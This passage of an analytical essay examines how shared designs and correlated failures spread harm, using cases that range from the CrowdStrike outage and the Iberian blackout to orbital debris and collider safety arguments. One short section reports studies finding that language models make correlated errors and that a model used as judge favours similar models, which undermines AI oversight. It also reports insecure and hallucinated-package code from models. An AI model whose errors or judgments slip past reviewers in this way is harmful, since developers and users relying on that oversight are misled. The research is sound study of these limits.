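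If the file had crashed every Windows machine, it would have hit at least a hundred times as many. Multiplying the loss by a hundred gives $540 billion, or half a percent of one year's world output. This could be too high, because Microsoft attributes the outage's broad impact to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services, and the average home computer matters less. It could also be much too low, because hospitals without working computers could not have sent their patients to a working hospital nearby. The outage left the hardware intact, and a flaw that destroyed the machines would be far worse, but manufacturers sell about 250 million personal computers a year and could replace 850 million in under four years if their own factories kept running.

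### One design tool, many products

CrowdStrike could send a correction through the same update channel that delivered the fault, at least to machines that still worked. The maker of a design tool often can't do this, because users build the designs themselves and the toolmaker may never learn where the products went. Correcting the tool then protects only products designed afterwards.

Software from Infineon, a German chipmaker, generated secret keys for smart cards and for security chips in laptops. To save time, it picked its prime numbers from a narrow family, and in 2017 researchers showed that an attacker could work out many of the keys. The flaw affected products with different makers and uses, including about 760,000 identity cards in Estonia.

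A shared design tool can make a large disaster more likely without making the average product worse. Suppose a thousand companies each design a pump, and each design has a 1% chance of containing a certain dangerous flaw. If the companies work independently, about ten designs will have the flaw, and the chance that thirty or more do is less than one in a million. If they all use one tool that either always or never makes the mistake, there is a 1% chance that all thousand designs have the flaw and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of flawed designs is ten in both cases, but only the shared tool creates a realistic chance of a disaster that requires hundreds of them.

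The same reasoning applies to checks. If two checks each miss a fraction *m* of flaws, and *φ* is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that gets past both is

*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*)

For two checks that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between the misses | Flaws that get past both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 10% |

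A company that pays for a second check may expect it to catch nine-tenths of what the first one missed. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two checks, the second catches less than half, and with full correlation it catches nothing. CrowdStrike's tests and its file checker were close to fully correlated for this particular fault, because none of them tried a pattern that used the 21st field on a program that supplied only 20.

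### How often separate designers make the same mistake

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write it separately and using the output that most of the programs agreed on. This works best if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random tests.

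Six of the programs never failed, and none failed on as many as 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 130 such tests, judging by the discrepancy that Knight and Leveson reported. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never discussed it made mistakes on the same parts.

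The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Voting among several of the programs still prevented many failures, though fewer than the theory predicted.

Language models have a lot in common because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

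*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, and also that a model used as a judge tends to give higher marks to models that resemble it. A developer who uses one model to write code and another to review it may therefore gain less protection than expected.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of *φ*. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both give the correct answer would then count as making the same error. These studies are more than a year old, and models have since improved, but a model can make fewer errors without its errors becoming less similar to those of other models.

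Much of the world's software now comes from these tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed to GitHub, a code-sharing site, at the end of 2024. The share has probably risen considerably since then, because people are adopting AI products quickly.

Veracode, which sells software security checks, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. Its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* states that the models chose the insecure one 45% of the time. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers plant their own code in a web page, the rate was 86%. Veracode has an interest in finding such problems. It also chose tasks in which the flaw was possible, so 45% is not the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe. But the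 86% rate suggests that many models have the same weakness.

A single model can also repeat its errors consistently. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) studied programs that tried to load nonexistent software packages whose names a model had made up. When they repeated a sample of the requests ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for people to install it.

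Lovable is a Swedish service that builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. Semafor reported in May 2025 that a scan of 1,645 apps made with it had found 170 that let outsiders read information about their users. Those 170 apps had different owners and purposes but the same kind of gap in the rules about who could read the database.

That was a leak of data from about a tenth of the apps, and nobody died. To do far greater harm, a shared flaw would have to be in equipment that lives depend on. It would also need a common trigger, such as a date or a type of input that arrives everywhere at about the same time. Without one, the products fail one by one, and engineers can learn from the early failures and repair the rest.

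### The Iberian blackout

A cascade can start without a common trigger, because each failure triggers the next. If one failure causes an average of *k* others, and *k* is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *k*) failures, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of connected units. *k* changes with conditions, so a power grid that is safe in the morning can be unsafe by noon.

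At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of supply and Portugal lost 5,900, according to Digital Substation. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever to result from excessive voltage.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Generators that absorb reactive power hold the voltage down. When one of them disconnects, the voltage rises, and protective equipment may then disconnect others. Voltage also rises when power lines carry less current.

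Around noon, the grid had begun to oscillate. Operators calmed it by connecting more lines and reducing the flow between Spain and France. These steps raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Shunt reactors can lower the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

| Time | Event |
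|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
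| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops carrying power to France |

ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report, shows that the whole sequence took 27 seconds. Automatic systems began to cut off customers, which is the standard defence when generators supply too little power. This could not stop the blackout, because the problem was high voltage. Cutting off customers raises the voltage further by lightening the load on the lines and removing equipment that absorbs reactive power.

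This cascade also had common causes. Spanish rules required renewable plants to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and ordinary power, so the plants did not respond when the voltage rose. Many generators had protection settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the system. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts (the limit in Portugal was 420), which left little margin before generators disconnected. The transformer near Granada disconnected when the voltage on its transmission side was only 417.9 kilovolts. If a shared design choice gives many units similar settings, they disconnect at similar voltages and each disconnection is likely to cause others, which can raise *k* across a whole grid.

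WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that it could not establish why some plants disconnected, because several plant owners had no fault recordings. The clocks on some equipment were also too inaccurate to determine the exact order of events.

The cascade stopped at the edge of the Iberian grid, when the lines to France disconnected automatically. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports a very short disruption in a small area of south-west France and no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. Operators then restarted the Spanish grid with power from France and Morocco and with plants that can start without outside electricity. According to Balkan Green Energy News, the grid was fully restored at 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain. The Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that 99.95% of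 demand was back by 07:00. Recovery was quick partly because the automatic protection that spread the blackout generally disconnects generators before high voltage can wreck them.

Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, half of them from causes such as generator fumes and fires. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared all deaths with the number that a statistical model would expect without a blackout. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had estimated 147 for Spain, with a range that included zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis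 and Riou found no clear excess, perhaps because some victims were so frail they would have died within days anyway.

About 55 million people live in the affected regions, so the 167 deaths amount to about 3 per million. Bostrom's threshold of 15% is 150,000 deaths per million, about 50,000 times as many. At the Iberian rate, a ten-hour worldwide blackout would kill around 25,000 people.

This scaling does not work for long blackouts. Water pumps, fuel deliveries and food storage all need electricity, so the death rate would rise sharply once reserves ran out. A failure could approach the threshold only if it kept power off for months across much of the world, most plausibly by destroying equipment faster than people could replace it. Large transformers can take years to order and build. But a cascade of protective disconnections leaves most of the equipment ready to restart. The world also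 has many separate grids, so damage this widespread would need a common cause.

### Collisions in orbit

Satellites in low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 kilometres, move at more than 7 kilometres a second. When two of them collide, they can break into thousands of fragments, and any fragment may hit another satellite. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that debris from such collisions could eventually accumulate faster than the thin upper atmosphere removes it. This chain reaction is slow, and the debris comes from objects that people have put into orbit.

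Operators prevent most collisions by moving their satellites. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated how soon a collision could follow if all manoeuvres stopped. They treated satellites somewhat like molecules in a gas. In a volume *V* with *n* satellites per cubic kilometre, the expected number of collisions per second is

½*n*²*AvV*

where *v* is the typical relative speed and *A* is the area within which two satellites might hit each other. The busiest layer, about 550 kilometres up, contains many of the satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. With two satellites for every ten million cubic kilometres, a relative speed of 10 kilometres a second and an area of 300 square metres, a layer 30 kilometres thick would have a possible collision about every 11 days.

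Because *n* is squared, doubling the number of satellites quadruples the number of collisions. Thiele and colleagues combined all layers and all tracked objects into one number, the CRASH Clock, which is the average wait for a possible collision. The past values here come from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026), and the latest comes from Thiele and colleagues. The last column is 1 − e^(−1/*τ*), where *τ* is the wait in days.

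| Date | Average wait without manoeuvres | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6% |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

A "possible collision" here includes two satellites passing within 10 metres of each other, which they may survive. Counting only passes within 4.8 metres raises the wait for June 2025 from 5.5 to 23 days. A change in method had already about doubled the June 2025 figure from the original one, which Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported. The trend is more reliable than any single value, since the wait shortened about thirtyfold between 2018 and June 2025 with either distance. The clock leaves out objects too small to track, and including them would shorten the wait.

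Total loss of control is hypothetical, but a common cause could come close to producing it. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes, so they depend heavily on working software and accurate positions. In 2019, the European Space Agency had to move a satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had hidden the rising risk. In May 2024, a solar storm made the upper atmosphere denser and its drag on satellites hard to predict. Nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, which made collisions even harder to forecast.

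The avoidance system can cause cascades of its own, because a satellite that moves aside may come too close to its neighbours. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) reports that one manoeuvre to avoid an outside object triggered up to 41 more within Starlink. These extra manoeuvres use up fuel and make positions less certain, though they are not collisions.

A first collision could happen within days of a loss of control, but the runaway growth of debris would take decades to centuries. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill rather than to a sudden end of all spaceflight. Satellites could keep operating, though at greater risk.

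People would therefore have time to restore control, launch fewer satellites and remove dead ones. Some regulators are already reducing the time allowed for removal from 25 years to five. SpaceX (2026) says it releases new satellites at low altitudes and screens them before raising their orbits, so faulty ones are less likely to become stranded higher up. Air drag clears debris at around 550 kilometres within years, but can take many decades or longer at 800 kilometres and above.

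Even the complete loss of low orbit would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Few people are in space at any time, and most of the harm on the ground would come from losing services such as satellite internet and some weather observations. Navigation satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, well above the danger. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, valued the whole space economy, including services from higher orbits, at $613 billion in 2024, or about 0.6% of world output. This figure misses some of the ways farming, shipping and disaster warnings depend on satellites, but world output was already roughly four-fifths of today's in 2018, which began with only about 1,800 working satellites in orbit.

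## Harm from a single event: runaway reactions and miscalculated effects

Orbital debris would take decades to build up, and Wentworth's fusion generator could kill millions by accident only if a great many people built one. But if one experimental device could accidentally devastate the world the first time somebody switched it on, the adoption thesis would be false, because the harm would be complete before a second person had decided to use it.

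### Bad luck or a failure to coordinate

This would be one of Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerabilities, where accidental devastation is the default outcome. He regards this type as the limiting case of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people would devastate civilization with it. A Type-0 vulnerability requires no malicious people, only responsible scientists who give the technology ordinary scrutiny, go ahead, and turn out to be wrong.

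Bostrom adds the condition that the disaster must come from bad luck, not from a failure to coordinate. Suppose everyone able to use the technology could make binding agreements with everyone else. If they would still go ahead, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the harms, the disaster is bad luck. If they would have preferred to wait, and went ahead only for fear of a rival, it is one of his Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. More careful science might prevent disasters due to bad luck, but removing the fear of a rival would require a treaty or some other form of trust.

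Bostrom's first example is an imaginary history in which the first atomic bomb sets the air on fire. In it, careful calculations in 1945 had put the chance of this at 1%, and settling the question would have taken ten more years. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 23 million expected deaths. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, would surely have liked everyone to wait, but they feared a German bomb and might have tested theirs anyway. Bostrom thinks the example fits his definition only ambiguously, because the explosion would be an accident but the decision to risk it would come partly from an arms race. Yet he adds that, according to Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, which may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb.

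Bostrom also imagines a case with no race against an enemy, in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the whole planet into another form of matter. He still finds some failure of coordination, since nations compete for scientific prestige, and research funders may care more about curiosity and less about safety than taxpayers do.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, trace the worry about igniting the atmosphere to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from fusion would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low. Robert Oppenheimer still thought the matter serious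 enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, an expert on radiation, and they concluded that they needed experiments to rule out such a reaction.

When the Manhattan Project tested the first bomb at the Trinity site in July 1945, no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the decision rested on theory. Compton reportedly said years later that the project would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. There are reasons to doubt his account, but even that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

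Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the theory in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946. A fire spreads only if each burning piece heats its neighbours faster than the heat escapes, so they compared the two rates.

To calculate the energy gained, they considered two nitrogen nuclei that fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (a electronvolt is a unit of energy used for single particles). They didn't know how often such collisions lead to fusion, so they deliberately overestimated it, and in one version assumed that the nuclei fuse whenever they touch.

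The energy lost is mainly X-rays. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy leaves the hot region. The three physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

*S* = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

The reaction can sustain itself only if *S*, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, is below 1. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* reports that *S* stays above 1 at every temperature. However, its abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, mentions one "disquieting feature", which is that *S* falls as the air gets hotter, down to about 1.6.

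The margin of 1.6 applies at roughly 100 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke say that a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume, because the alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy. At 100 billion degrees, the nitrogen nuclei alone in a ball of air with that radius would hold as much energy as some 17,000 megatons of TNT. Trinity released about 0.02 megatons, nearly a million times too little. The abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that even with a far bigger bomb the electrons would lose more energy to light through Compton scattering, which widens the margin further.

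Konopinski and his colleagues still ended by calling for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

The question of whether a nuclear explosion could start a runaway reaction came up again after Trinity, because that test's harmless outcome proved little about bombs a thousand times as powerful. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) addressed public fears that the Navy's planned tests might start a chain reaction in water. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 Los Alamos calculation had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, without starting a runaway reaction.

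In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked what conditions a planet would need for a runaway nuclear reaction to spread. They found that neither Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain one. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, could sustain the reaction, but starting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 of the largest Soviet bombs.

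The atmosphere was therefore never a Type-0 vulnerability. Less reassuringly, the measurements that Oppenheimer and Compton wanted came several years after the test.

### Castle Bravo

Scientists from the same community that ruled out atmospheric ignition later got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands under the code name Castle Bravo. Bostrom reports that its designers predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and that it released 15. They had assumed that only lithium-6, one of the two natural forms of lithium in the bomb, would contribute to the reaction, but the other form, lithium-7, contributed even more.

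Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that experts in a hard science made this mistake even though they knew the stakes were high. The experts' general theory was sound, but their model of this explosion left out an important reaction.

Castle Bravo's true yield was 2.5 times the prediction, and an error of that size in the ignition calculation would have been enough to eliminate the margin of 1.6. But the bomb designers wanted the most likely yield, while Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit on the danger, so they exaggerated the fusion rate whenever they were unsure of it. They could also rely on the enormous gap in temperature. However, exaggeration protects only against errors in the quantities someone has thought to include, and the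 bomb designers had not thought to include lithium-7.

Castle Bravo also shows why most miscalculations stay far below the catastrophic threshold. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so 2.5 times the energy extends that distance by only about 36%. A larger error would still have produced a bounded explosion. An error can turn a local accident into a global one only if it causes people to miss a tipping point, such as a safety factor that is really below 1.

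### Starfish Prime

Eight years later, a single bomb did have an unexpected effect around the planet. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Radioactive debris from the bomb also released huge numbers of fast electrons. The Earth's magnetic field trapped them, and they formed an artificial radiation belt around the globe.

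Planners had expected some of this, because smaller tests in 1958 had produced weak belts. The new belt was much stronger and lasted longer than they had predicted, and some electrons were still there about five years later. Radiation damaged solar cells and electronics, and at least six satellites failed, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test.

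A single decision by one government damaged satellites belonging to others who had no part in it. This is the kind of reach that the independence thesis requires, and it was far more direct than the spread of CFCs, which took decades of purchases. But the harm was small because only a couple of dozen working satellites were in orbit. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water.

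### Black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay

Physicists have also had to consider whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. The debate concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Both smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Ord and colleagues describe three feared outcomes.

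Ordinary matter consists of electrons and two kinds of quark, called up and down. *Strange matter* would also contain a third kind. If it is more stable than ordinary matter, a small negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, could attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter. The strangelet would keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth.

A collision might also create a tiny black hole. Theory predicts that it would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this. A black hole that did not evaporate might sink into the Earth and slowly absorb it.

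Vacuum decay could occur if empty space is not in its lowest energy state. A strong enough disturbance could then tip a small region into a lower state, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light. Life could probably not exist inside the bubble.

The standard reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars all the time without causing a disaster. Many have more energy than any accelerator can produce. CERN estimates that they have already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone. If that many trials pass without a disaster, the chance per trial is probably below about 3 in 100,000. That would still be far too high for a risk to everyone alive, so the argument depends on the Moon and the stars, which provide vastly more trials.

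One weakness of the cosmic-ray argument is that a cosmic ray hits a particle nearly at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at great speed and may pass straight through the Moon. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave their products almost standing still, with plenty of time to do harm. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this problem for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. The number of stellar explosions astronomers see therefore limits how many dangerous strangelets such collisions can make. From this limit, Dar's team estimated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of RHIC's operation.

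The other weakness is a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets do not, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. RHIC had been running for five years by then, and its safety case had overlooked the effect. They estimated the risk from the Earth's age instead. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year. The selection effect matters most for vacuum decay, because nobody could see the bubble coming. It matters less for black holes and strangelets, since astronomers can check that other bodies have survived.

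In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. First, several theories imply that such black holes would decay quickly. Second, if they did not decay, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them long ago, and it has survived. Third, if they somehow lost their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to catch them. Astronomers see many such stars that are very old.

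### How far to trust a very small probability

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). When an estimate is that small, it is worth asking how likely the argument behind it is to contain a mistake.

Ord and colleagues turned this question into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

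P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety study can estimate only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The second term is the chance that the argument is flawed, times the chance of catastrophe if it is. Suppose that both of these are one in a thousand, as in Ord and colleagues' example. Their product is one in a million, and this sets a floor under the total:

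| Probability in the safety study | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly changes estimates of ordinary risks, but it completely replaces very small estimates. Lowering an estimate from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore makes almost no difference to the corrected figure.

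One in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet estimate for RHIC took about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure.

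Ord and colleagues then asked how low the LHC's risk would have to be for society to accept it. If society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of catastrophe, P(*X*), could be at most 1.5 in 10 million, given the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a number without an argument for it.

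Such an argument may be easier to find than Ord and colleagues suggest. Most mistakes in a safety paper would not affect the actual danger, because an arithmetic error does not make strange matter stable. A strangelet disaster requires strange matter to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider to produce a lump of it, the lump to have a negative charge, and the lump to react readily with nuclei. If each of these had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would be one in 10,000. Multiplying by the chance of a flaw gives a total of one in 100 million, or 65 expected deaths. But the 10% figures are guesses, so this calculation supports a modest version of Ord and colleagues' point, that someone has to estimate the chance of catastrophe given a flaw and defend the estimate.

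They argue that their method doesn't forbid ordinary acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that these are safe. When no plausible mechanism leads to disaster, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety studies at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in 10 million.

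The best remedy Ord and colleagues offer is to add separate arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. As with CrowdStrike's checks, a shared blind spot would remove much of that protection. They also recommend that other groups repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous.

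### Whether runaway conversion is self-replication

The adoption and independence theses concern only artifacts that do not replicate themselves, so whether they apply to a process that turns surrounding matter into more of itself depends on whether that counts as replication. A vacuum bubble expands and a black hole gets heavier, but neither copies itself. An ignited atmosphere would be a chain reaction, like fission, with air as its fuel.

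The strangelet is the hardest case to classify. Ord and colleagues describe a single lump that grows by converting matter, without copying itself. But if the lump broke into pieces that each went on converting matter, the pieces would be copies that no human had decided to make. It therefore seems best to treat runaway conversion as a chain reaction unless the product splits into new units that can start the process again.

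On this reading, the adoption thesis is false of some imaginable artifacts, because a collider that started such a reaction would destroy the world without anyone adopting it, but the thesis may still be true of every artifact that physics allows. The independence thesis requires a credible mechanism, and decades of work have made each of these mechanisms less credible.

Counting all runaway conversion as self-replication would save the adoption thesis, since these disasters would then fall outside it, but would also make it less useful. To rely on the thesis, an engineer would have to know beforehand that a new device can't start a conversion, and nobody knows that in a Type-0 vulnerability.

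A single device that draws no fuel from its surroundings can do only as much harm as its own energy allows. An explosion that killed everyone in the world's largest urban area, about 40 million people, would reach about 3% of Bostrom's threshold.

Human institutions can also turn a small accident into a catastrophe. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators took it for a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active before the Russians established that the rocket was harmless. A single scientific instrument might have set off a nuclear war without widespread adoption or exotic physics. But the deaths would have come from people launching weapons on purpose, so the danger comes more from arsenals on alert than from rockets.

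### Mapping dangerous technologies in advance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that this comparison treats invention as random. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies and what each one depends on, like the "tech trees" in computer games, so that they could examine each branch for dangers before anyone reached it.

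He argues that a car mechanic has a good idea of what the parts do and which ones tend to fail, without knowing every detail of every part. Researchers could start from exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits before anyone can build it. They could combine this with expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations, using methods that can rank options even when the information is vague.

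Critics may object that there are far too many possibilities to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to present knowledge. Ćirković answers that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, claimed that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Ćirković concedes that such examples do not prove the mapping can succeed, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics.

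A map of hazards based on current knowledge can miss hidden dangers. One drawn from the best knowledge of 1953 would have included hydrogen bombs but shown lithium-7 as a harmless ingredient. A cruder rule might work better. Bostrom suggests that accidental devastation is a significant risk mainly when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions, and researchers can often check for that without knowing what might go wrong. The atomic bomb would have failed this check in 1942, while the LHC would have passed most of it because cosmic rays produce similar collisions. The remaining questions about the LHC would have concerned slow-moving collision products.

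A good map of hazards could also help someone cause harm deliberately, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information. The map's makers could publish the hazards that nobody could exploit and withhold those that somebody might want to cause. If there had been a way to ignite the atmosphere, it would have been hard to decide whether to publish it, because every laboratory would have needed to know about it to avoid an accident, but a single malicious reader could have used it on purpose.

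## How soon a hidden harm is noticed and how far it can be undone

No list of dangerous technologies will be complete, so people will discover some hazards only once a product is in use. The damage then depends on how quickly they correct the mistake and how much of its effect they can undo.

### Four steps of correction

1. **Signal:** somebody notices more injuries than expected.
2. **Attribution:** investigators trace the injuries to the product.
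3. **Stopping:** makers, regulators or users end its sale and use.
4. **Clean-up:** people deal with the units still in place and the damage already done.

A harm can be noticed late because it is rare, slow or easy to mistake for an ordinary illness. Sometimes people notice it but don't tell anyone. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an unpublished early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeats in which nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. According to the paper, drugs of this class probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s.

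It takes longer to identify what caused injuries when they have another plausible cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, a December 2025 report from CIOMS, an international council on medical science, describes how experts usually assess a signal that a medicine may be causing harm. They rank the signal by urgency, check that it is real, and then test it on independent data. These checks take time, but without them regulators would withdraw good drugs because of false alarms.

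Stopping a harm can take even longer than identifying its cause. Leaded petrol stayed on sale in some countries for decades after others had acted on the evidence. After the CrowdStrike outage, clean-up caused most of the delay. These delays add up, so detecting a harm sooner helps little if the product then stays on sale for years.

### What a trial can miss

Suppose a product injures a proportion *p* of its users. The chance that a trial of *n* people includes no injury at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After a trial without a single case, researchers can therefore be 95% confident only that

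*p* < 3/*n*

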